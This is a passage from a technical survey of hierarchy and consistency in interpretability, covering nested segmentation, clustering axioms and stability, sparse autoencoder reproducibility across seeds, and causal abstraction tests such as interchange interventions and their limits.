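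This can go wrong in a row of five pixels with the values 0, 0, 0, 2 and 7. The three zeros merge first. With k = 5, their group can then merge only across a difference of up to 5/3, or about 1.7, so the pixel with value 2 stays out. Single pixels can merge across a difference of up to 5, so the 2 then merges with the 7.

With k = 8, the zeros can merge across a difference of up to about 2.7, so they merge with the 2. The new region has four pixels and an internal difference of 2, so its limit is 2 + 8/4 = 4. The 7 stays out because it differs from the 2 by 5, which is above that limit.

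| k | Regions |
|---|---|
| 5 | {0, 0, 0}, {2, 7} |
| 8 | {0, 0, 0, 2}, {7} |
| 12 | {0, 0, 0, 2, 7} |

The boundary moves by one pixel between k = 5 and k = 8 because an early merge, which only the higher k allows, makes a region larger and therefore harder to merge later. Raising k can even increase the number of regions. If the pixel with value 2 has two neighbours with value 7, one above and one below, then k = 5 gives two regions and k = 8 gives three. Guimarães, Cousty and colleagues (2012), in *An Efficient Hierarchical Graph Based Image Segmentation*, found the same in a photograph, where raising k increased the number of regions from 8 to 14.

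They fix this by going through the links once and giving each a number, instead of running the program separately for each k. The number is the lowest k at which the regions on both sides could merge, given the merges already assigned to lower values of k. Thresholding these numbers gives all the levels. In the row of five pixels, the link between the zeros and the 2 gets the number 6, because three zeros can merge across a difference of 2 only if k/3 is at least 2. The link between 2 and 7 gets the number 5, because the 2 is still alone at k = 5. So 2 and 7 merge at 5, everything merges at 6, and no boundary moves. On a photograph of 321 by 481 pixels, computing the whole hierarchy took 2.7 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds for a single run of the original program.

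However, the repair involves choosing a number for each link. The 2 and the 7 may merge at k = 5. Between 6 and 12 they may not, because the 2 now belongs to a larger region, and from 12 on they may again. *Hierarchical segmentation from a non-increasing edge observation attribute* shows that the merging test behind the repair behaves this way in general, and proposes other ways to choose the number. Choosing 12 instead of 5 gives a hierarchy in which the zeros absorb the 2 first. Both hierarchies nest perfectly, but the one built with 5 agrees with the original program at k = 5 and not at k = 8, while the one built with 12 does the opposite. *Hierarchizing graph-based image segmentation algorithms relying on region dissimilarity* requires each level to be as close as possible to what the original method gives at the same setting.

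Nesting may also make individual levels worse. In *A Graph-Based Hierarchical Image Segmentation Method Based on a Statistical Merging Predicate*, Guimarães and Patrocínio (2013) compared the original program with the repaired one on 100 photographs of single objects, scoring how well the regions covered the object, with 1 as a perfect score. Both versions scored 0.85 when several regions together could cover the object. When a single region had to cover it, the score fell from 0.73 to 0.63, a clear loss, although they describe the results as quite similar. They also repaired another program with the same two faults, and its single-region score rose from 0.58 to 0.64. So nesting doesn't always reduce accuracy, although the repaired program also tended to keep some very small regions at coarse levels.

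### When is a granularity setting a scale?

A setting is a scale in the strict sense only if raising it can merge groups but never split or rearrange them. To test this, one has to check that units that share a group at one setting also share a group at every coarser setting. Counting groups is a poor test, since the row of five pixels had two regions at both k = 5 and k = 8. This definition of a scale comes from image analysis, and applying it to neural networks is an inference from that work.

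The circuits that the circuit-finding method ACDC produces at different thresholds may not nest, because early deletions affect later tests. The Felzenszwalb–Huttenlocher program has a similar weakness. Thresholding a single set of scores at different levels avoids the problem, as it does with a saliency map, but it produces nested circuits rather than nested groups.

Like dictionary size, the weight λ on a sparse autoencoder's sparsity penalty is not a scale by construction. The training loss looks like the formula for scale sets, with reconstruction error as D and the sparsity penalty as C. But the proof that the best cuts are nested assumes one fixed tree, and training a separate autoencoder for each λ is more like the free search over the row of six pixels. Several latents also usually fire at once, so they don't divide activations into separate groups.

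Changing two settings at once can also produce partitions that are not nested. Soille and Najman describe a method with one limit on the difference between neighbouring pixels and another on the range of values within a region. In a row of pixels with the values 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 20 and 23, limits of 1 and 4 merge the first five pixels and leave the last two separate. Limits of 3 and 3 merge the last two and leave the first five separate, because together they would span a range of 4. Neither partition refines the other, although all the groups come from one tree. Similarly, an explanation with a larger dictionary and a stricter sparsity limit may be neither finer nor coarser than the one it replaces.

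A method can also produce nested groups without learning anything about the data. Assigning random numbers to the boundaries between pixels in a row gives a valid hierarchy, and so would merging a network's neurons at random. If a method produces nested levels by construction, the nesting is no evidence that its groups are the right ones. It is more informative to measure how much worse each level fits than the best explanation of the same complexity that doesn't have to nest. In the row of six pixels, the nested explanation has a misfit of 27, compared with 21.3 for the best one that doesn't have to nest.

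## How stable can the boundaries between groups be?

A family of groups can nest perfectly and still change when someone repeats the analysis on slightly different data. Clustering theory, which studies methods that sort items into groups by the distances between them, has exact results on how much of this instability can be avoided. In interpretability, the items could be neurons or latents, and the distance could be any measure of how differently two of them behave.

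### Kleinberg's theorem

In 2002 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg proposed three axioms for a method f that turns a table of distances d into a single partition f(d). Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, restate them as follows.

Scale invariance means that the unit of measurement makes no difference:

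f(βd) = f(d) for every β > 0

Richness means that the method rules out no partition in advance. For every partition P there are some distances d with f(d) = P.

Consistency means that stronger evidence for a grouping must not overturn it. Suppose that d′ differs from d only in that some items in the same group have moved closer together and some items in different groups have moved further apart. Then

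f(d′) = f(d)

Kleinberg proved that no method satisfies richness, scale invariance and consistency together, and an example with three items shows why. Richness means that some distances between the items, say 3, 4 and 5, put all three in one group, and others, say 10, 20 and 20, keep them all apart. Dividing 10, 20 and 20 by ten gives 1, 2 and 2, and scale invariance requires the items to stay apart. But shrinking 3, 4 and 5 to 1, 2 and 2 only reduces distances within a single group, so consistency requires the items to stay together, which is a contradiction.

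Any two of the axioms are compatible. Single linkage repeatedly merges the two groups whose closest members are nearest to each other, and which axiom it violates depends on when it stops. Stopping at a fixed distance violates scale invariance, stopping at a fixed number of groups violates richness, and stopping at a fixed fraction of the largest distance violates consistency. A researcher who always divides a model's latents into exactly 50 groups therefore violates richness, perhaps unintentionally.

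Kuroda and colleagues consider consistency the most questionable of the three. If the distances within a group shrink unevenly, the group can split into two tight clumps, and a consistent method must still treat them as one group.

### Many valid trees with a common core

A tree of nested groups can keep the old group and add the two clumps inside it, so Kuroda and colleagues rewrote the axioms for methods that return such trees. Scale invariance stays the same. Richness now requires that for every partition, some set of distances gives a tree containing all its groups. Consistency now requires that if the groups of a partition are in the tree, they stay there when the evidence for them gets stronger, though the tree may gain other groups. They also state that renaming the items must not change the result. The contradiction disappears because every tree contains both the whole set and the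 single items.

In fact, uncountably many methods satisfy these axioms. One family of them accepts a group C if

(largest distance within C) / (smallest distance from C to an outsider) < η

where η is a number above 0 and at most 1. Groups that pass this test can't partly overlap. If x and y were in one group, y and z in another, and neither group contained all three, then the first test would require y to be closer to x than to z, and the other test would require the opposite. Each value of η gives a different method.

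Single linkage also satisfies the axioms, provided that it carries out tied merges all at once. So does a rule that Bryant and Berry published in 2001. The two can disagree about four items with these distances:

| | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| b | | 2 | 3.5 |
| c | | | 3.5 |

Both methods start by grouping b with c. Single linkage then adds a, because a is only 3 away from b. For two members of a candidate group and an outsider, Bryant and Berry's rule takes the outsider's distance to the nearer member and subtracts the distance between the two members. For every way of splitting the group in two, the average of this difference over all pairs with one member on each side must be positive. For {b, c, d} and the outsider a, the differences for the pairs (b, c), (b, d) and (c, d) are 1, −0.5 and 1.5. Splitting off b, c or d gives averages of 0.25, 1.25 and 0.5 respectively,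 so the group passes. {a, b, c} fails, because splitting off a gives an average of −0.5. One valid tree therefore contains {a, b, c} and another contains {b, c, d}, but no tree can contain both.

Kuroda and colleagues proved that uncountably many valid methods conflict with one another in this way. But they also proved that for every valid method there is some η, which may depend on the size of the group, such that the method finds all groups that pass the ratio test at that η. For any finite collection of methods, every method therefore finds the groups that pass at the smallest of their η's. Kuroda and colleagues call these shared groups a common backbone.

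The reason is easiest to see with a slightly stronger consistency axiom, which applies to one group at a time and allows distances between outsiders to change freely. By richness, the method finds a group C for some distances d. Let m be the smallest distance within C and N the largest distance from C to an outsider. Now take new data in which the largest distance within C is less than m/N times the smallest distance from C to an outsider. Rescale the data so that this smallest distance to an outsider is N. Every distance within C is then below m. Compared with d, no distance within C has grown and no distance from C to an outsider has shrunk, so by the axiom the method must find C again.

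How well separated a group has to be depends on which methods are in the collection. Since η can be arbitrarily small, the only groups that all valid methods find are the whole set and the single items. A natural further axiom is that if the distances already form a tree (an ultrametric), the method must return exactly that tree. Every valid method that also satisfies this axiom finds all groups that pass the test with η = 1.

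But groups that barely pass that test are fragile. If four items are all at distance 1 from each other, no pair forms a group, but shortening one distance by a ten-billionth makes that pair a group. A slightly smaller η prevents this.

These axioms and a table of distances therefore can't identify one correct hierarchy of a network's units. Kuroda and colleagues don't discuss neural networks, but their theorem suggests the more modest aim of running several methods and relying on the groups that all of them find, especially those with a wide gap around them. Groups that only some methods find may be useful, but they depend on the choice of method. Choosing one level of the tree as the final answer also brings back Kleinberg's problem, because the result is a single partition.

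### Single linkage and its price

A stronger set of conditions leaves only one method. Carlsson and Mémoli (2008), in *Persistent Clustering and a Theorem of J. Kleinberg*, consider methods that give every merge a height. Their main condition is that moving items closer together may merge groups but must never separate them. More precisely, if the items of one data set can be mapped to items of another without increasing any distance, then items that share a group at height r in the first must also share one at height r after the mapping. The method must also merge two items on their own at a height equal to their distance, and it may not merge anything below the smallest distance in the data.

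Single linkage is the only method that meets these conditions. If two items are at most r apart, we can map a pair at distance exactly r onto them. That pair merges at height r, so the two items must share a group at that height, as must all items connected by a chain of such steps. Now suppose that no chain with steps of at most r connects x and y. Collapsing each set of connected items into a single point increases no distance and leaves points that are all more than r apart, so none of them merge at height r. If x and y shared a group at that height, their points would too, so x and y must be in different groups.

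Complete linkage, which defines the distance between two groups as the largest distance between a member of one and a member of the other, breaks the main condition. Suppose A and C are 3 apart, B and C are 4 apart, and A and B are 5 apart. A and C merge at height 3. If the distance between A and B falls to 2 and the other distances stay the same, A and B merge first, and C joins them only at height 4. At height 3.5, A and C were in the same group before the change but are in different groups after it, although no distance has grown.

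This uniqueness doesn't contradict the result of Kuroda and colleagues, whose axioms ignore heights and only compare data sets with the same items.

Single linkage is also stable in a precise sense. Its merging height for two items is the longest step on the best chain between them:

u(x, y) = min over all chains from x to y of the longest step in the chain

If no distance changes by more than ε, then the longest step in each chain changes by at most ε, and so does each merge height. *Characterization, Stability and Convergence of Hierarchical Clustering Methods* (Carlsson and Mémoli, 2010) proves a general version of this bound that also covers data sets with different items, and shows that complete linkage and average linkage are not stable in this sense.

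Three points on a line make the difference clear. Let d(a, b) = 1.00, d(b, c) = 1.01 and d(a, c) = 2.01, and then exchange the first two distances. No distance has changed by more than 0.01, but b now merges with c first, and a has to join the pair. The height at which a and b come together changes as follows:

| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Single linkage | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Average linkage | 1.00 | 1.51 |
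| Complete linkage | 1.00 | 2.01 |

If we started from 1.0000 and 1.0001, the change in the data would be a hundred times smaller, but the jump in complete linkage would be just as large.

The boundaries between groups can change even when the merging heights are stable. For example, at a threshold of 1.005, single linkage gives {a, b}, {c} before the exchange and {a}, {b, c} after it. The partition at a threshold t is guaranteed to stay the same only if no merging height lies within ε of t. This supports a recommendation in Carlsson and Mémoli's 2008 paper to look for partitions that persist over a long range of heights.

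The drawback of single linkage is chaining. If a hundred items lie near 0 on a line and another hundred lie near 10, single linkage merges the two groups at a height of about 10. Adding just nine items, at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9, lowers that height to about 1. The stability theorem doesn't prevent this, because adding an item in the middle of an empty gap counts as a large change to the data. Complete linkage never merges two items below the distance between them, so it keeps the two groups separate up to a height of about 10. In a network, a few latents that respond to two topics could join two otherwise separate families in the same way.

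Carlsson and Mémoli (2010), in *Classifying Clustering Schemes*, attribute the problem to the fact that single linkage ignores density. Average and complete linkage partly account for density, which helps explain why practitioners prefer them despite their instability. A compromise is to change the distances before applying single linkage. The clustering program HDBSCAN raises the distance between two items, where necessary, to the larger of their distances to their k-th nearest neighbours. With k = 5, the crowds in the example merge at a height of about 3 instead of 1. The bound on heights still holds, because if no distance changes by more than ε, no distance to a k-th nearest neighbour does either.

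### Stable and wrong

A method that puts even-numbered neurons in one group and odd-numbered ones in another is perfectly stable, but its groups reveal nothing about the network. Many methods instead choose the grouping that minimises an objective function, and they can have the same problem. Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál showed in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006) that, for large samples, such a method is stable if exactly one grouping achieves the minimum, whether or not that grouping reflects the real structure. If symmetry in the data produces a tie, the result depends on small random differences between samples.

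The k-means method, for example, looks for the k groups with the smallest total squared distance between the items and their group's average. Suppose the data form three equally large clumps at 0, 4 and 10, and someone asks for two groups. Joining the clumps at 0 and 4 gives a squared distance of 4 per item in those clumps, while joining those at 4 and 10 gives 9. Every large sample will therefore produce the same two groups, although there are three clumps. If the middle clump moves to 5, the two distances are equal and the grouping varies from sample to sample. Two is the wrong number of groups in both cases, but a stability test would detect the problem only in the second.

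Instability is therefore stronger evidence against a grouping than stability is for it, though even instability may only mean that several groupings describe the data equally well.

### Retraining a sparse autoencoder

With sparse autoencoders, stability is in question even before the latents are grouped, because a second training run may not produce the same latents. Two autoencoders can also perform equally well with different latents. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to a change of random seed. But *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is subtitled "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

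Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared the latents directly. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on one MLP block of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same eight billion tokens in the same order for both, so only the random starting weights differed. Since latents have no fixed order, they used an algorithm to pair them one to one in the way that maximized the average cosine similarity between partners. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They paired the latents once by their encoder vectors and once by their decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

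By this measure, the two autoencoders shared 42 per cent of their latents. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents each, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Even among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35 per cent of the latents in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret, such as one that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

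*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song et al., 2025) argues that consistency across training runs can be high, and reports a score of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k largest entries. This can be reconciled with Paulo and Belrose's result because the score is an average similarity between matched dictionary directions, whereas Paulo and Belrose counted the latents above a similarity threshold. If 60 per cent of pairs had a similarity of 0.98 and the other 40 per cent had 0.53, the average would be 0.80, but only 60 per cent would pass the threshold. Paulo and Belrose did find separate clusters of high and low similarities, which an average would not show. Their criterion is also stricter because it requires the encoder's vectors to match as well.

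Stability also depends on architecture and training. Song and colleagues' argument concerns well-chosen architectures. Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap rises with longer training and falls with more latents or a higher k. ReLU autoencoders with the older sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of small ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2 had found more than 90 per cent of latents shared. Sparse autoencoders therefore have no single stability figure. For an auditor relying on a particular latent, the share of latents above a threshold is more useful than the average.

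*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, supports the split between stable and unstable latents and suggests a reason for it. It varied the seed, model, layer, dictionary size and type of autoencoder, and estimated for each latent how likely a similar one was to reappear. The stable latents were mainly responsible for reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones contributed little individually, and most responded to rare surface forms of text. As a group, though, they lay in regions of activation space that reappeared from run to run.

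Simple geometry shows how this can happen. Suppose that one autoencoder describes a three-dimensional space with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another uses (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. The directions within each set are perpendicular, and both sets span the same space. But no direction in one set has a similarity above 0.67 with any in the other, so none match at a threshold of 0.7. The coarse account, which describes only the space, is then reproducible, but the finer account in terms of single latents is not.

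Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way of dividing up activations rather than a list of the features that the model uses. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They accept that a new seed changes the latents but argue that a fixed set of basic features exists, and that a dictionary of limited size recovers the most common ones first. Two dictionaries should then share the features that are common in the training data of both. They tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors, using dictionaries with 16,384 latents each and different training texts. Between 26 and 59 per cent of directions matched at a threshold of 0.7, and common features were more likely to match. For principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions in data, the figure was at most 15 per cent and usually close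 to zero. This is good evidence that the matches don't depend on one particular set of texts, but even at the top of the range about four directions in ten didn't match.

Dictionaries can also agree because of how they were trained. Paulo and Belrose mention a study that matched latents between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. The team that trained those autoencoders told Paulo and Belrose that they had all started from the same random seed, which probably contributed to the matches.

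## When does a coarse causal account contradict a fine one?

A grouping that nests perfectly and reappears with every random seed can still mislead someone who uses it to decide what to change. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) introduces the problem with an example from medicine. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a single cause of heart disease. They put patients on diets that changed it, and some experiments found that higher total cholesterol reduced heart disease while others found the opposite. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective, so two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects. The effect of a higher total on heart disease is therefore undefined unless we specify which kind has risen.

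A researcher who merges units of a neural network runs the same risk. Causal abstraction is the theory of when such merging is safe.

### Two routes to one outcome

A causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that computes its value from the inputs and the other variables. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves all other equations unchanged. Activation patching is an intervention in this sense.

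Let L be the fine model, for instance the network itself, and H the coarse account. To compare them, a researcher needs a map τ that turns fine states into coarse ones, a map ω that turns fine interventions into coarse ones, and a map δ that does the same for inputs. The two levels agree if, for every input x and every intervention i on an agreed list,

τ(L_i(x)) = H_ω(i)(δ(x))

The left side is the result of intervening on the network and then simplifying the outcome. The right side is the result of simplifying the intervention first and then applying it to the coarse account. If the two results always match, Rubenstein and colleagues call H an exact transformation of L. Where the models involve chance, the probabilities have to match. The two levels contradict each other on any intervention for which the results differ.

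The map ω must also preserve how interventions build on each other. Suppose the fine model has two variables, X1, which is normally 1, and X2, and the coarse account records only their sum. Setting X2 to 0 makes the sum 1, and then setting X1 to 0 as well makes it 0. In the fine model, the second step leaves the first in place. But if ω maps the steps to "set the sum to 1" and "set the sum to 0", the second undoes the first. An auditor who switches off parts of a network one after another needs a coarse account in which each step leaves the earlier ones in place.

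Whether a coarse causal account contradicts a fine one depends heavily on the list of interventions. In the six-unit network that returns the larger of two numbers, the shortest account failed when a researcher patched in middle values from another run. It would still be an exact transformation if the list contained only changes to the inputs. Some interventions also have no coarse counterpart. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe 99 voters in three groups of 33, with a coarse model that records only the votes per group. Running an advertisement means the same thing at both levels, but forcing voter 3 to vote yes doesn't correspond to any particular group total. The coarse model makes no prediction about that intervention, so it doesn't contradict the fine one.

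Beckers and Halpern also show that if the list contains no real interventions and each model has only one possible input, any two models are exact transformations of each other, however unrelated they are. They therefore tighten the definition in stages. The routes must agree for every probability distribution over the inputs, which gives what they call a uniform transformation. The map ω must follow from τ, so that nobody can choose it to hide a mismatch. Finally, every coarse state must come from at least one fine state, which rules out a coarse model with an extra switch that corresponds to nothing in the fine model. This last condition resembles the no-new-structure rule of scale-space theory, though they arrive at it independently.

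Their strictest version, constructive abstraction, gives each coarse variable its own group of fine variables. The groups cannot overlap, but they can leave out some fine variables. If a researcher builds a series of levels this way, the groups nest.

### Swapping an intermediate sum

It is impossible to try every intervention on a neural network, so Geiger and colleagues recommend interchange interventions, which set a variable to the value it would have under a different input. These values have a clear meaning because both the network and the coarse account determine what they should be.

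Take a network that adds three numbers by first computing a + b and then adding c. The base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input, which supplies the replacement value, is (4, 5, 6):

| Run | a + b | c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Source | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Base, with a + b from the source | 9 | 3 | 12 |

The swap changes the coarse account's output from 6 to 12. If a researcher has located a + b correctly in the network, making the same swap there must also produce 12. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network and the coarse account give the same output.

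Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran this test on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model that they had trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without errors. Because a network may spread a + b over many neurons, they rotated the coordinates of the residual stream, swapped up to 256 of the new coordinates and rotated everything back. They searched for the rotation that made the swaps succeed most often.

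Up to layer 4, a, b and c could be located separately. By layer 11, only the complete sum could be located. In between, a + b matched the network better than a + c or b + c, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so c can't affect its computation at b. But no partial sum matched the network on all swaps. An account that records only the final total was perfectly accurate at every layer, but it doesn't explain how the model adds.

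Pîslar and colleagues respond by letting the account vary with the input, so that the network may add a + b first on some inputs and do something else on others. They assign inputs that no account fits to the trivial account. There is then a trade-off between the share of inputs that have a real explanation and the accuracy of that explanation. In their two experiments, combined accounts explained more inputs than single accounts at every level of accuracy.

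### Labels that hide a difference

Suppose that someone simplifies the addition network further and records only whether a + b exceeds 5 and whether the total exceeds 10. With c = 3, the natural rule is that the total exceeds 10 whenever a + b exceeds 5. The swap from the source (4, 5, 6) confirms it, but a swap from (2, 4, 1) doesn't:

| Value of a + b | Exceeds 5? | Total with c = 3 | Exceeds 10? |
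|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | no | 6 | no |
| 6 | yes | 9 | no |
| 9 | yes | 12 | yes |

The values 6 and 9 have the same label but lead to different outcomes, so no rule that uses only the label and c can give the correct outcome for both.

A high score can hide failures. If a and b are random whole numbers from 1 to 10, the rule fails only when they add up to 6 or 7, which happens for 11 of the 100 pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy is then 89 per cent, and about 26 random swaps are enough to find a failure with 95 per cent probability. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) say in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* that the number of tests needed depends on how rare the failures are rather than on the size of the network. They confirmed this for sorting programs they had compiled into transformers of increasing size.

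The fix is to choose labels whose members all behave alike. As long as c is always 3, the label "a + b exceeds 7" works perfectly. If c can be anything from 1 to 10, the coarsest labelling that works has nine classes: one for each value of a + b from 2 to 9, and one for all values from 10 to 20. How much detail a coarse account can drop thus depends on what else can vary.

Several fields have arrived at this condition. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) applies it to medical treatments, where merging several versions of a treatment is valid so long as all of them lead to the same outcome. Méloux and colleagues point to equivalents in neuroscience and statistical physics. In probability theory it is known as lumpability, and it concerns Markov chains, which are systems that move at random between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Let p_ik be the probability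 of moving from state i to state k. One may merge states into groups if, for any two groups A and B and any two states i and j in A,

Σ_{k in B} p_ik = Σ_{k in B} p_jk

For example:

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

States 1 and 2 behave differently, but both lead to state 3 with probability 0.3, so merging them loses no information needed for the coarse prediction. If the second row were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the probability of leaving the merged group would be 0.3 or 0.7, depending on which state the chain is in. An average of the two would depend on how often the chain visits each state, which an intervention can change. Beckers and Halpern require the routes to agree for every distribution, which guards against the same mistake.

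With c fixed at 3, the addition network is a Markov chain whose transition probabilities are all 0 or 1. The label "exceeds 5" merges two states that lead to different groups. Causal abstraction is more general than lumpability because it also covers interventions on single variables.

The Markov chain also shows why every level needs its own test. With the altered second row, the division into {1, 2} and {3} fails, but the coarser division that puts all three states into one group passes, as it always does. A coarse level can therefore be consistent with the network even when a finer level nested inside it isn't. Similarly, the account of GPT-2 that recorded only the total passed, while more detailed accounts did not.

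### Errors along a chain of levels

If a detailed account B is an exact transformation of a network A, and a short account C is an exact transformation of B, then C is also an exact transformation of A. Rubenstein and colleagues proved this by applying one map after the other, and Beckers and Halpern proved the same for uniform transformations. When both steps are exact, an auditor can rely on C without going back to the network.

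Accounts of trained networks are seldom exact, so it matters how errors accumulate. Méloux and colleagues measure them with what they call the causal abstraction error. It is the average distance between the ends of the two routes over a random sample of interventions. For distance, they use total variation, which is 0 if the two outcomes have the same probabilities and 1 if they have nothing in common. They proved that

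E(A, C) ≤ E(A, B) + E(B, C)

For instance, if the two errors are 0.02 and 0.05, the short account describes the network with an error of at most 0.07. If the first error is zero, the two sides are equal.

The proof compares three outcomes for each intervention, all in the vocabulary of C: C's prediction, B's prediction after simplification, and the network's outcome after simplification. The distance between C's prediction and the network's outcome is at most the distance from C's prediction to B's plus the distance from B's prediction to the network's outcome. Simplifying two outcomes can't increase the distance between them, so this second distance is no larger than it was in B's own vocabulary. Averaging over interventions gives the result.

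This holds only if random interventions on A, once translated into B's terms, have the same distribution as the interventions used to test C against B. Méloux and colleagues assume this, and note that it is enough to sample uniformly at every level if each coarse state corresponds to the same number of fine states.

That condition is easy to break in the addition network. Let A contain a and b as separate whole numbers from 1 to 10, and let B record their exact sum, with c fixed at 3. Let C record only whether the sum exceeds 11, and predict from this whether the total exceeds 13. C is wrong only when the sum is 11, because the total is then 14. A researcher who tests C against B by picking one of the 19 possible sums at random finds an error of 1/19, or about 0.05. B is exact, so the bound implies that C's error as an account of A is at most about 0.05. But 10 of the 100 possible pairs add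 up to 11, so the actual error is 0.10. The test would have given the correct figure if the researcher had picked pairs at random and used their sums.

This assumption fails whenever someone tests the lower step on one set of prompts and the upper step on another. Measuring the largest error instead of the average avoids the problem, provided that the test of the upper step includes every intervention that can arise from below, but the largest error is harder to estimate from a sample. The simple bound can also fail when the distance used is Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Méloux and colleagues then need an extra term that grows with the square root of the second error, which is larger than the error itself when the error is small (0.1 for an error of 0.01).

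The same reasoning can be used to check explanations. If B and C each describe the network well, they can't disagree much, because under the same assumption E(B, C) is at most E(A, B) + E(A, C). So if two accounts disagree by 0.3, at least one of them must have an error of 0.15 or more. A researcher can find this out from the two accounts and a map between them, without running the network, but can't tell from this which account is at fault.

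### Models for several levels at once

Recent work extends the theory to arrangements more complicated than a chain. Schooltink and Zennaro (2026), in *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings*, map several detailed models into different parts of one coarser model. In their example, one model covers hunters, deer, squirrels and berry bushes, and another covers wolves, eagles, squirrels and two species of deer. Both fit into a coarse model with only humans, predators, deer and squirrels. Merging simulated data from the two models in this way gave more accurate estimates of the joint numbers of deer and squirrels than using either data set alone.

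Interpretability researchers are in a similar position when they have found separate circuits for separate behaviours and want one overview of the network. But Schooltink and Zennaro warn that several detailed models can be consistent with a coarse model without determining it. Neither of their wildlife models contains both hunters and predators, so neither can represent how hunting affects wolves. Similarly, studying two circuits separately doesn't establish how they interact.

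Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, show that a single equation of the two-route kind covers most published definitions. They also propose a stricter definition, in which each equation of the coarse model must match its own piece of the fine model. Ordinary constructive abstraction compares only the results of whole interventions. The stricter definition is closer to what an auditor needs to examine one part of a coarse account and find the mechanism behind it. It is not yet known how often real examples satisfy this definition.

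However, consistency under intervention doesn't require nesting. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) learn the coarse model from measurements of the fine one instead of testing a model proposed by an expert. They assume that the fine variables influence each other only through a small number of hidden factors, and prove that these factors form a uniform transformation of the fine model. A fine variable may belong to several factors, which suits neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts but means that an auditor can't assign each neuron to a single factor.

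### Maps that do the work themselves

All these definitions take the map τ as given, and a different map can turn a wrong account into a correct one. In one of the test cases that Méloux and colleagues built, the fine model computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3. The coarse account has m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3. Swapping m between runs always gives the same output at both levels, so interchange intervention accuracy doesn't detect the mistake in m. But if the researcher may multiply m by 1.5 when moving from the fine level to the coarse one, the coarse account is correct.

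The freedom to choose how network states are grouped and labelled is the basis of the main objection to causal abstraction as a test of explanations. For example, a network might add b and c first, and then a, while a researcher believes that it starts with a + b. At the input layer, the researcher treats the pair (a, b) as one unit and labels each pair with its sum. Swapping the pair (4, 5) from the source run into a run where c = 3 gives 4 + (5 + 3) = 12, as the wrong account predicts. Every other swap also matches the account's predictions, because the researcher's labels supply the sum a + b, which the network never computes.

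In deeper layers, where the network has mixed the numbers together, the map has to be more complicated, but it can still succeed if different inputs lead to different hidden states and enough hidden states produce each possible output. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved under fairly general assumptions that unrestricted maps can align any neural network with any algorithm. They also trained flexible maps on language models with random weights, which can't identify indirect objects, and reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on that task, so a perfect score with such a map is evidence of the map's flexibility rather than of how the network works.

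One reply is to allow only simple maps. Pîslar and colleagues used rotations, and their result for GPT-2 is informative because the test could fail and, in the middle layers, partly did. This restriction assumes that the network stores its variables along straight directions, so a correct account will fail the test if the network stores one along a curve. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility is too much. Simplicity isn't a complete defence either, since labelling a pair with its sum is also a very simple map.

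Méloux and colleagues, who include one of Sutter's co-authors, combine three restrictions: they require groups that don't overlap, intervene on several variables at once, and disturb the units that the coarse account leaves out. The third restriction exposes the wrong account of the addition network. That account leaves out b + c, so it implies that overwriting this value won't change the output, but replacing 5 with the 11 from the source run changes the output from 6 to 12. In another of their test cases, a hidden path affects the output only if two left-out variables differ, and only the measures that disturbed such variables found it. Méloux and colleagues say that these restrictions reduce the problem without eliminating it. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, likewise treat alignment with an algorithm as necessary but not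 sufficient, partly because several circuits and algorithms can fit the same network.

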